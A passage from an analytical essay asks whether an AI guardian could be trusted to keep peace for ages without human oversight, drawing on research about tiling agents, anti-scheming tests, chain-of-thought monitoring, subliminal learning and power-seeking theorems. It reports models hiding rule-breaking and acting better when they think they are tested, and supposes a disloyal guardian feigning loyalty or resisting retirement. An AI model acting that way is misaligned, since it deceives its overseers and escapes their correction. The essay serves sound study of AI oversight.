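| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventors run out of major inventions, or one power is too far ahead to lose |
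| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or let one succeed | Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers |

Foreign countries can influence a society without invading it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then went back to them after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would remove both kinds of influence.

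The argument is right that a constitution needs people to enforce it, and that those people grow old, change their minds and can lose wars. The average constitution's lifespan of 17 or 19 years is therefore very weak evidence of how long an institution run by copies of a well-tested AI system would last. But a council that leaves human successors in charge still faces all four causes.

It is hard to say how much longer a government would last if its leaders didn't age. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. He could still lose a war or fall to a coup.

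The same problem arises with causes that nobody has noticed. Suppose each of the four known causes has a 0.5% chance per year of bringing down a government, and some unknown cause has a 0.1% chance. The total risk is about 2.1% per year, so governments last about 48 years on average. Removing the four known causes raises the average to 1,000 years, but still leaves practically no chance of lasting a million. The unknown cause would have been hard to notice beforehand, because it would have caused only about one collapse in 21, and historians might well have blamed those collapses on something else.

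Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their list isn't exhaustive. They address the internal causes with a separate argument that AI systems could check each other and prevent drift. The council would need that argument to be right, because removing the familiar causes of collapse doesn't show that there are no others.

Some causes of failure may also appear only after the old ones have gone. Destroying the last stocks of smallpox, for example, would once have nearly ended the threat, but within a few decades biologists had learned how to make such a virus from scratch. No government has ever ruled the whole world for a century, so nobody knows what would tend to go wrong if one did.

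Preventing invasion and revolt would also have prevented some good outcomes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's Reich, and rebellions have ended many other tyrannies. A council that makes its peace immune to both has to be very confident about whoever holds power inside it.

Constitutions give a particular reason to worry about leaders already in office, whom Elkins and colleagues found to be the usual threat to a constitution. Three of the four causes in the table involve a government losing power to someone else or passing it on. But Vargas was already president of Brazil in 1937, so he didn't need to conquer the country or overthrow its government.

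## Whether a guardian can be trusted once nobody checks it

Vargas could discard Brazil's constitution because he was already president and nobody with the power to stop him used it. If the council leaves a machine guardian in charge and dissolves itself, the machine will probably be harder to stop than he was. The councillors therefore have to decide beforehand whether they can trust it.

People can't establish that a guardian is trustworthy by predicting everything it will do. A guardian worth having would be better than they are at noticing plots and settling quarrels, and if they could predict all its decisions, they could make those decisions themselves. The guardian will face the same problem as it rewrites its own programs or builds replacements over a million years, because each version will have to approve a later one whose reasoning it can't predict.

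### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in the abstract in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it makes successors that share its important properties, as one tile repeats across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held that a realistic agent has to approve a successor by reasoning about how it decides, without knowing what it will decide. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to imagine minds cleverer than our own. Similarly, a chess player can bet on a program that plays better than she does because she knows it chooses moves that tend to win, even though she can't predict them.

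Proof is attractive here because small risks add up. If a machine rewrote itself a billion times, and each change had a one in a billion chance of corrupting its goals, it would have only about a 37% chance of keeping its goals intact.

Suppose the guardian acts only when it has proved from a fixed set of axioms that the act won't start a war. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The obvious justification is that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, and that whatever follows from these axioms is true.

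The guardian can't prove the second half of that. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on the subject, explains that trust between agents of this kind means being able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if the guardian uses a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S.

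Let S be "the successor's next act is safe", and suppose the guardian has proved that if S is provable, then S is true. Logicians can construct a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". The guardian can reason as follows.

1. If L is provable, then "if L is provable, then S" is provable too, because that is what L amounts to.
2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, because a proof can be checked step by step.
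3. From the first two lines, if L is provable, then S is provable.
4. By assumption, S is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, then S is true.
5. Line 4 is L itself. The guardian has therefore proved L, which makes L provable, and S follows from line 4.

This argument doesn't depend on what the successor is like, and it would work just as well if S were "0 = 1". A guardian that could prove that all its own proofs were reliable could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove that any act was safe.

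*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself only on questions it has already settled. A guardian with this limit would have to work out each of its successor's decisions in advance, which would leave little reason to build the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. Even if both machines reasoned perfectly, the first could not prove that the second did, so the obstacle is not evidence that the successor is unsafe.

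The difficulty comes from vouching for every proof at once. ZFC, the standard foundation for mathematics, has infinitely many axioms, but any single proof uses only finitely many of them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite selection of its own axioms. It can even prove that such a proof exists for every finite selection. But unless ZFC is inconsistent, it can't prove that all its axioms together are consistent. An auditor would be in much the same position if she could certify any account book you brought her but could never certify that all future books would be in order.

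### Weaker successors, and other ways round

The guardian can prove the soundness of a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. If level 0 is the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, level 1 adds the claim that everything provable at level 0 is true, level 2 adds the same claim about level 1, and so on. A guardian at level 100 can prove that a level 99 successor is sound, and that successor can do the same for one at level 98. After 100 handovers, the latest guardian is at level 0 and can't justify building another of its kind.

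This is less serious than it sounds if the guardian only has to last for a fixed period. If it replaced itself every 20 years, a million years would take 50,000 handovers, so the founders could start it at level 50,000. Each step down removes only a rather abstract claim about provability, which might not affect anything a guardian of cities has to work out. But the founders would have to limit the number of handovers in advance, and the guardian would be able to prove less after every improvement in its speed or knowledge.

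Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to stop the decline, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Each produces an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper offers another way, in which agents reason about what they are entitled to assert rather than about what is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead describes agents that hold consistent beliefs, for which they have strong evidence, but don't always know whether they know something. Such an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, so line 2 of the argument above fails and Löb's theorem no longer follows. This seems closer to how people reason. It removes an obstacle to trust, but the guardian would still need some positive reason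 to think its successor safe.

Too much self-trust also causes problems. Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later discussed in their survey *Vingean Reflection* (2015). Suppose the guardian must eventually dismantle an old weapon, but it doesn't matter when. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the job gets done, so it can leave the weapon alone. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, as does every later version, so the weapon is never dismantled.

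### Trust that falls short of proof

A guardian doesn't have to be certain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that certainty about the world is impossible. To prove anything about its surroundings, a machine has to assume how likely different surroundings are and how reliable its own memory is. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. A successor could start a war despite a flawless proof that it never will, if a sensor breaks or the axioms leave out some way of starting wars.

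In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents who reason with probabilities. A guardian that reasons this way can, without contradicting itself, think it 99% likely that its successor reasons well.

The guardian's confidence in later successors then depends on the source of the remaining 1% risk. If it is the chance that the original design is flawed, and a sound design copies itself faithfully, the guardian can be 99% confident in its 50,000th successor too. If each handover brings a fresh risk, the risks accumulate, as they did for the chain of trained protectors. Even a one in 10,000 risk per handover leaves less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000 handovers.

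*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The program sets these prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time the prices become sensible, even for statements about the program's own future prices. The program can therefore come to assign a high probability to its later judgements being good before it has worked out what they are.

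The guarantee concerns the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that the program's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to reason. A guardian that had reasoned this way for a million years might deserve a good deal of trust, but the council would have to leave when it had been reasoning for only a short time.

### When an agent has no wish to change its successor

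Demski and colleagues define trust more narrowly than Baier or Nguyen. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two agents can be a person and a machine, or the same machine at different times.

Many ordinary ways of making decisions fail this test. Suppose the guardian threatens to bombard any city that starts a war. If a city starts one anyway, bombarding it would kill people without undoing what has happened, so a guardian that weighs only the consequences from that moment on won't carry out the threat. Because the cities can predict this, the threat doesn't deter them. The guardian would therefore like to alter its later self to guarantee retaliation, which means it doesn't trust its later self by this definition.

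Updateless decision theory, which the programmer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict. An agent that follows it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so its earlier and later selves agree about the bombardment, even if others object to it.

Demski and colleagues prove several results about such agents. The simplest covers an agent that chooses at the start what it will do in every possible situation. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it is built, then any plan that involves rewriting itself has an equally good counterpart in which it behaves as the rewritten agent would, without the rewrite. So it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But no real machine could plan for everything in advance, and an agent that did would have no unknown later decisions to trust.

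The more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, somebody asks an agent twice to press a green or a red button and wipes its memory in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other self will press red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green both times would pay more. Similarly, a guardian could stay with a mediocre policy for centuries because each version of it expects the others to do so.

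Their main theorem covers this second kind of agent and is consistent with the Vingean principle, since the agent knows how it will decide but not what it will decide. The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response to one situation and may not set off further modifications, so the theorem doesn't cover a guardian that replaces itself with a new design. The agent must also be able to tell how good its future choice will be before knowing what it is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

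*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up whose proofs deserve some caution, tries to relax this last demand. It concludes that an agent's errors in judging its future choices add up instead of multiplying, and that under further conditions their average shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. That would be encouraging for many purposes, but less so for a guardian, because an average can shrink to zero while serious mistakes keep happening. A guardian that blundered at its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th decisions, and so on, doubling each time, would make 20 blunders in its first million decisions. Any one of them could end the peace, even though the guardian's error rate would be only 0.002% and still falling.

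Demski and colleagues expect that better theorems will still have to restrict permanent self-modifications. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because at no finite time has it seen all the consequences. The council would be making a change of this kind if it dissolved itself for ever.

These theorems are also about whether an agent's character lasts, not whether it is good. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could trust its successors completely. A councillor might also have poor reasons for not wanting to modify the guardian. If the only change on offer were to switch it off, she might prefer to leave a mediocre guardian running, and by this definition she would trust it. Demski and colleagues treat human trust in a machine as a separate application, and ask whether people would have reason to wish they had built it differently. They say that tiling theorems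 are still far from offering significant practical advice.

### A guardian that no longer needs anybody

A guardian that was more like a government than a single machine, with many departments, budgets and rules, could come to serve people badly even if its programs never changed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, economies and cultures now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately control them, for example by voting or refusing to buy from a company. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

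States have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend the vote. Tax collection also relies on most people paying without being forced to. Similarly, businesses make things that people want largely because people have money to spend, which they have largely because businesses need their work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

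Suppose machines take over nearly all work, so that labour's share of income falls from 60% to 3%. Before the change, a general strike would have stopped at least three-fifths of production, and probably almost all of it, since most factories can't run without workers. Afterwards, it would stop hardly any. The state would get its taxes from the profits of machines and would have less reason to care what its citizens thought, even if nobody had plotted against them.

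This might happen in the council's civilisation. The council leaves behind a constitution, an elected assembly and a large administration of machines that each do their assigned job honestly. Machine courts work faster than human ones, so cities send them more and more cases. The assembly can't follow the administration's accounts, so it asks the administration for summaries. Young people stop studying law, because there are no careers in it. After 200 years every rule the council wrote is still in force, the elections are still fair and the assembly still has the power to dismiss the administration, but no member understands what would happen if it did.

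In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing quickly. Each part of society can also undermine the others. For example, firms that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder to use the law against them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

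Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman counted it as a strength that a state run by loyal machines could ignore strikes. But whatever lets the guardian ignore people who might bring it down also lets it ignore the people it is supposed to look after.

### Does dependence really protect people?

A society can depend on people and still treat them badly. Slaveholders depended heavily on the labour of the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people in bondage. A guardian with no use for human work would at least have no motive to force anybody to do it. Kulveit and colleagues grant that societies that relied on people have done abhorrent things, and claim only that such societies eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. That is a low standard, which some very cruel societies have met for centuries, but it still gives people some protection.

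A society can look after some people it doesn't need, but that doesn't show that a state would go on looking after its whole population if it needed none of them. Many people who do no work live comfortably because law or affection protects them. Retired people in rich countries get pensions, and few parents treat a child according to what the child will one day earn. However, retired people vote, children have parents, and the state that protects both still depends on everyone else.

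Oil-rich countries come closer to a test, because their governments can raise money without taxing their citizens much. Several are harsh autocracies, which is consistent with the argument. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens for money, if they are well established beforehand. However, Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, so it hasn't shown whether those institutions would survive if the government didn't need its citizens at all.

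The argument also relies on the kind of competitive trap that Alexander described. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect firms that keep people in charge of decisions to lose out to rivals that use faster machines. They think a society that refused to use the machines would struggle to keep refusing, because somebody would always have a motive to use them. A guardian with no rivals could forbid their use. It could permanently reserve the courts for human judges, for example, which would make the courts somewhat slower but wouldn't deprive the guardian of anything it needed.

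That is a good defence of a single dominant guardian with well-chosen, stable goals. The main point still stands, though, because only the guardian's goals would protect people. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a more serious objection to leaving behind a set of rules and many competing organisations, each of them harmless, than to leaving one machine that really cares about people. The case for the one machine depends entirely on whether anybody can tell that it cares.

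### What current AI systems show

Nobody has built a guardian of civilisation, but people have tested AI systems for some of the qualities that one would need.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, in 26 kinds of test that covered more than 180 situations unlike those in training. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

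That is a large improvement, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited the reasoning to add or remove such remarks, the models behaved better if they thought they were being tested and worse if they thought they weren't.

If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves in them, but misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.4%, while its rate in real use would be 2%. Even a true rate of 0.4% would be far too high for a guardian. With one real temptation a year, it would have only about a 2% chance of resisting every one for 1,000 years. The researchers designed their situations to provoke misbehaviour, so ordinary use should produce less of it, but a guardian of everything would meet some extraordinary situations.

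Reading a model's reasoning can reveal things that its behaviour doesn't show, but this may not stay possible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, warns that developers could lose the opportunity by rewarding models for reasoning that looks good, or by building models that don't reason in words. A council therefore can't assume that a more capable guardian's reasoning will be easier to read.

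Machines might eventually help by repairing faults in other machines. If developers gave ten known alignment failures to automated researchers, meaning AI systems that do research, and the researchers fixed all ten, a guardian might be able to look after its own successors. The layered supervision that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose would then become more plausible. But ten successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. Somebody would also have identified those ten failures beforehand, whereas a guardian left alone would have to find its own faults, including any that affected its judgement of what counted as a fault.

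Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the kind of model that developers replace within a few years, so their percentages are almost no evidence of how a machine built to last for ages would behave. The problem with the tests may last longer, because it arises whenever a system can tell whether it is being watched, and there is no obvious reason why a wiser machine would find that harder.

### Why good behaviour under supervision proves so little

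The guardian might offer to earn the council's trust by serving 1,000 years on probation. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why such offers are weak evidence. They discuss whether the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't destroy them if it gained overwhelming power through AI, but their reasoning applies equally well to a guardian.

A sacrifice shows good intentions only if someone with bad intentions wouldn't make it. A disloyal guardian would gain even more from being trusted than a loyal one would, because it could then rule as it pleased. It would behave perfectly for 1,000 years, like the patient enemy who waits out the council's trial withdrawal, and the council would learn very little about whether its guardian was loyal.

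Patell and Guest think penalties that apply only when a commitment is broken are more promising. For example, a country could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked. But the penalty has to outweigh what the country would gain by attacking, and a guardian that controlled the whole civilisation could take back any deposit or do without it.

They call this the power shift problem, because evidence about how somebody behaves now may not apply once they have far more power. They pair it with the type shift problem, in which the intentions change. The guardian might be sincere on the day the council leaves and change later. Growiec and Prettner allow for this in their scenarios of human extinction. A machine that has taken control might do no harm for a long time and turn dangerous only after it learns something new or gains a new ability. Its goals might also be unstable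 as it develops. In that case a test for lying would have found nothing, because the machine was not lying when it was tested.

Patell and Guest still think modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war between the United States and its rivals, because the rivals can't be sure that the United States will ever gain such power or would want to abuse it. The reassurance also has to last only until the rivals catch up or circumstances change. The council, however, knows that the guardian will have overwhelming power, because the council is giving it that power, and needs the guarantee to outlast every change in circumstances.

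### Binding the machines that come next

The council could try to build a machine that can't start a war, or won't help anyone else start one, instead of relying on the guardian's intentions. Patell and Guest call a step that rules out a future action a foreclosure guarantee. They say that developers don't yet know how to make AI systems refuse a type of request reliably, and that outsiders would find it very hard to verify that the guarantee was real. The machine could also make an innocent discovery that somebody else turned into a weapon, they add.

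AI systems already help to develop later AI systems, so a guarantee about one system is worth little if that system can help to build another without it. Patell and Guest suggest a rule under which system *n* would refuse to help create system *n* + 1 unless *n* + 1 came with the guarantee and followed the same rule.

Such a rule has to refer to itself, as in "never start a war, and never build a machine that lacks this whole rule". If the first guardian's rule is only "never start a war", the guardian may be free to build a machine that will. Adding "and never build a machine that would start a war" covers the second guardian but not the third, because a peaceful second guardian could build a warlike third one. However many generations the founders list, the rule won't cover the one after the last. A guardian that obeys the self-referring rule still has to judge whether its successor's design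 contains the whole rule, which is the problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started with.

Machines can also pass on traits that nobody intended them to. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues prompted a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that they contained only numbers, then used them to train a second copy of the original model. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect didn't carry over when the two models weren't copies of the same original. A guardian that inspected its successor's training material for hostile ideas could find none and still pass on a flaw of its own, particularly if it built the successor from a copy of itself.

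The rule also binds only the guardian and its successors. If a city could build a powerful machine without the guardian's help, that machine could lack the guarantee, so somebody would have to watch for secret projects. Patell and Guest mention tracking large amounts of computing power as one way to do so, and they accept that this would be relatively intrusive.

Patell and Guest warn that even if engineers overcame all of this, the result would still carry major risks. Many researchers regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as essential for correcting accidents, and engineers would be deliberately suppressing that ability by building in a rule that no successor may drop. The technique would also work for any principle, so it could preserve a founder's belief that digital workers feel nothing through 50,000 generations of machines as easily as it could preserve a ban on war.

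Better engineering makes this second danger worse. If there is a 10% chance that the founders wrote in a serious moral mistake, and each machine passes the rule to the next without fail, there is a 10% chance that the mistake is permanent. A less reliable mechanism would eventually lose the mistake, but it would be just as likely to lose the ban on war. The founders could instead make the guarantee expire every century unless somebody renewed it. Later generations could then drop the mistake and keep the ban, but only if somebody still had the authority to refuse renewal.

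## What continued control is worth and what it costs

A rule that expires every century needs somebody who can refuse to renew it, so somebody would have to keep part of the council's power. Keeping that power takes effort and creates new dangers. It may be worth keeping if it removes enough risk, and some people would want it or object to it for reasons that have little to do with risk.

### The goal that is never finished

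Suppose the council tells a machine to destroy ten old missiles and gives it no other goal. The machine melts them and calculates a 99% chance that it has succeeded. But a camera may have been faulty, so looking again would raise that probability slightly, while stopping would not. The machine looks again, then builds better cameras, then digs up a mountain for metal to make more. It never reaches a point where doing nothing is the better choice.

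Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, illustrates it with a machine whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. The summary classes this as "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at everybody else's expense. It also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that being clever doesn't make anyone want to depose their masters. That's true, but it doesn't answer the argument, because the machine with the missiles takes the mountain for its metal and not out of any wish to rule.

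The argument is frightening only if the machine is powerful. A weak machine with the same goal would only waste some cameras. But a small mistake in a machine's goals becomes catastrophic when the machine has a decisive advantage over everyone else, according to a summary of the same chapter published by IEET, a technology think tank.

A councillor can fall into the same habit. She might reasonably be 80% or 90% confident that the peace will last without her, but she will never be certain, and another century of watching would always help a little. If she cares only about the chance that the peace survives, and her watching does no harm, she will never stand down.

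Both of them could stop once another check wasn't worth the resources it would use. Say each new check halves the machine's remaining doubt and uses resources worth one ten-thousandth as much as destroying the missiles. The first check cuts the doubt from 1% to 0.5%, which is well worth it. After six checks the doubt is about 1 in 6,400, and a seventh wouldn't be worth the resources. Even if destroying the missiles mattered so much that the resources for a check were worth only a billionth as much, the machine would stop after 23 checks, provided that later checks used no more than the first. But the machine has to care about the resources it uses. If other people's mountains count for nothing in its goal, it can go on using them up.

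Limited goals would also help. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons, goals that need few resources, and aversion to risk as reasons for a machine to avoid ambitious investments. These traits suit a machine with ten missiles better than one with a civilisation to look after. A guardian that cared only about this year's peace wouldn't plan to conquer the galaxy, but it might keep the peace this year by promising every city something it couldn't deliver the next.

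Another possibility is a threshold. One of the reading group's commenters cites the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people "satisfice" rather than optimise, meaning they choose an answer that is good enough and move on. A machine that needed only 99% confidence could stop as soon as the missiles had melted. But digging up the mountain also gets the machine above 99%, so a threshold alone gives it no reason to prefer the modest plan. It also needs a small penalty for using resources, so that it picks the plan that uses the fewest resources among those that are good enough. The founders must also choose the threshold with care, because a risk that is acceptable for one century adds up over many.

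Another commenter proposes adding an instruction to leave the world otherwise undisturbed, and argues that a machine able to understand "make ten paperclips" should also understand that. This is a fair point about a machine that learns what words mean from people, but the machine might not act on what it understood.

### What the power-seeking results establish

Some researchers have tried to prove that machines with many different goals would try to keep their power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied machines that move between a finite number of states of the world, receive a reward in each, and always follow the best possible plan. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well such a machine would do on average across possible goals.

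For example, a machine might have to choose between shutting down and going through a door to three rooms, where it could settle in one for good. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, a machine that cares about its long-run average reward goes through the door. More generally, whenever shutting down is best, swapping its reward with that of one of the rooms makes going through the door best. Turner and colleagues give a larger example, the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is best under most ways of assigning rewards.

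The result doesn't depend on a survival instinct, and it can also favour harmless behaviour. Turner and colleagues note that a machine crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would remove options. They only conjecture that machines would also gather resources at other people's expense. Their proofs cover perfect plans in simplified worlds, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

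The same reasoning applies to the council. A councillor can pursue almost any goal, from peace to better opera houses, more easily in office. Her ability to think of good uses for her powers is therefore poor evidence that the peace depends on her having them.

David Thorstad, the critic of the time of perils hypothesis, doubts that theorems like this one support fears of an AI takeover. His central objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is that something can help an agent achieve its goals without the agent being motivated to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that showing machines threaten humanity requires showing that they would want power badly enough to permanently disempower everyone to get it, which is a much stronger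 claim than that they would avoid shutdown.

He also objects to counting goals. He imagines giving the machine another option, "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which it counts sheep and from which it can't return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so engineers could solve the problem by telling machines about it. But if a clever machine would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, we can infer little from the number of states, either about Dreamland or about shutdown.

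We also can't learn much about the goal a machine has from the goals it might have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done doesn't make that more likely.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the criticism, adds that the models leave out designers' choices and treat machines as wise enough to conquer humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. It cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume almost nothing about a machine's designers, we can expect the machine only to preserve its options, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. None of these tendencies need involve conquest,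 but they are still worrying in a guardian because they would also keep it from retiring.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) partly addresses the point about designers. Training rules out some goals but leaves many others. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a machine on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its training equally well. When they moved the coin, the machine still ran to the end instead of to the coin. Krakovna and Kramar show that, in a sufficiently new situation, most of the goals that fit a machine's training are better served by avoiding shutdown. If there are nine suitable states it could keep returning to, at least nine such goals are better served by avoiding shutdown for every one that is better served by accepting it.

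That takes training into account, but they also assume that the machine picks one of those goals at random. People don't extend their values at random. A woman who has never robbed her neighbours doesn't become a likely thief when she moves to a new city, though nothing in her upbringing strictly ruled it out. Thorstad thinks language models generalise sensibly too. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, with good reasons. That is some evidence that it understood the instruction, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a machine would do with real power, especially since models have behaved better when they thought they were being tested.

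Thorstad seems right that the theorems don't predict a takeover. But the council would be handing its guardian enormous power, so the guardian wouldn't have to seek any. The council's narrower worry is whether the guardian would let people correct or retire it. The theorems are a good reason not to assume that a machine will accept retirement just because nobody told it to resist, though they don't show what a carefully designed machine would do.

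### When a guardian costs more than it saves

A councillor could use a simple rule to decide whether to keep guarding the peace or leave. The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each year of peace is worth *v*, that an unguarded peace has a constant chance *h*₀ of ending each year, and that nothing after it ends has any value. Without a guardian, the peace lasts 1/*h*₀ years on average, so its expected total value is *v*/*h*₀.

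A guardian lowers the yearly chance from outside dangers to *h*₁, but costs *c* per year and has its own chance *m* of ending the peace, perhaps by going wrong or falling into the wrong hands. The expected total with a guardian is (*v* − *c*)/(*h*₁ + *m*). If distant years count as much as near ones, guarding is better when

(*v* − *c*)/*v* > (*h*₁ + *m*)/*h*₀

The left side is the fraction of each year's value that remains under the guardian, and the right side is the fraction of the danger that remains. A guardian that uses up half of what makes life good must therefore cut the danger by more than half.

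Let *h*₀ be 0.1% per year and *h*₁ be 0.01% per year, and suppose a guardian reduces the value of each year by a tenth. Without a guardian, the peace is worth 1,000 good years.

| Yearly chance that the guardian itself ends the peace | Expected total with the guardian, in good years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | Guard |
| 0.05% | 1,500 | Guard |
| 0.08% | 1,000 | Equal |
| 0.1% | 818 | Leave |

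In the last row, the guardian stops nine-tenths of the outside danger but is itself as dangerous as everything it protects people from.

The rule also shows when a guardian that was once worth having should go. Suppose *m* is 0.05% and better defences cut the unguarded danger from 0.1% to 0.05% per year. The peace is then worth 2,000 good years without a guardian. With one, it is worth at most 1,800, even if the guardian removes every outside danger, because the guardian's own danger and drawbacks remain. As outside dangers shrink, a council that has not changed could become the largest remaining threat to the peace it guards.

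The answer changes if people value each year about 1% less than the one before. Leaving is then worth about 91 good years, while guarding, with *m* at 0.05%, is worth only about 85, because the guardian's drawbacks begin at once and most of its benefits are centuries away.

Nobody can measure these hazards precisely, and using an average can be badly misleading. If *m* is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, its average is 0.1%, and according to the table it's better to leave. But a guardian with no faults produces 9,000 good years and a faulty one about 430, so guarding produces about 4,700 years on average. A councillor who cares about the average should therefore keep the guardian, although there's an even chance that her descendants will be worse off than with no guardian.

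### What it is worth to be able to choose later

Oversight can also be valuable because it lets people find out more before they do something they can't undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer can build on a wild valley later, but nobody can restore the valley once it has been built on. If people will learn more about the valley's worth, comparing only building now with never building makes building look too attractive, because it leaves out the chance to wait before choosing. Economists call the value of being able to wait option value.

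Suppose the guardian wants to build a dam that would flood a valley and power three cities. The valley has a 60% chance of being as ordinary as it looks, in which case the dam is worth 10. Otherwise the valley contains something irreplaceable, and the dam is worth −10. Building now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a survey would show which is true, the guardian could build only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The survey is therefore worth 4, and the guardian should wait for it unless the delay would lose more value than that.

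An overseer can provide information that improves a decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she always chooses what is better for her, the robot never does worse by letting her decide, because she would only stop a plan that was bad for her. The paper compares this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot keeps its off switch because it treats her decision to use it as evidence about what she wants.

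People make mistakes, of course. If the overseer of the dam decides wrongly with probability *e* in either case, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

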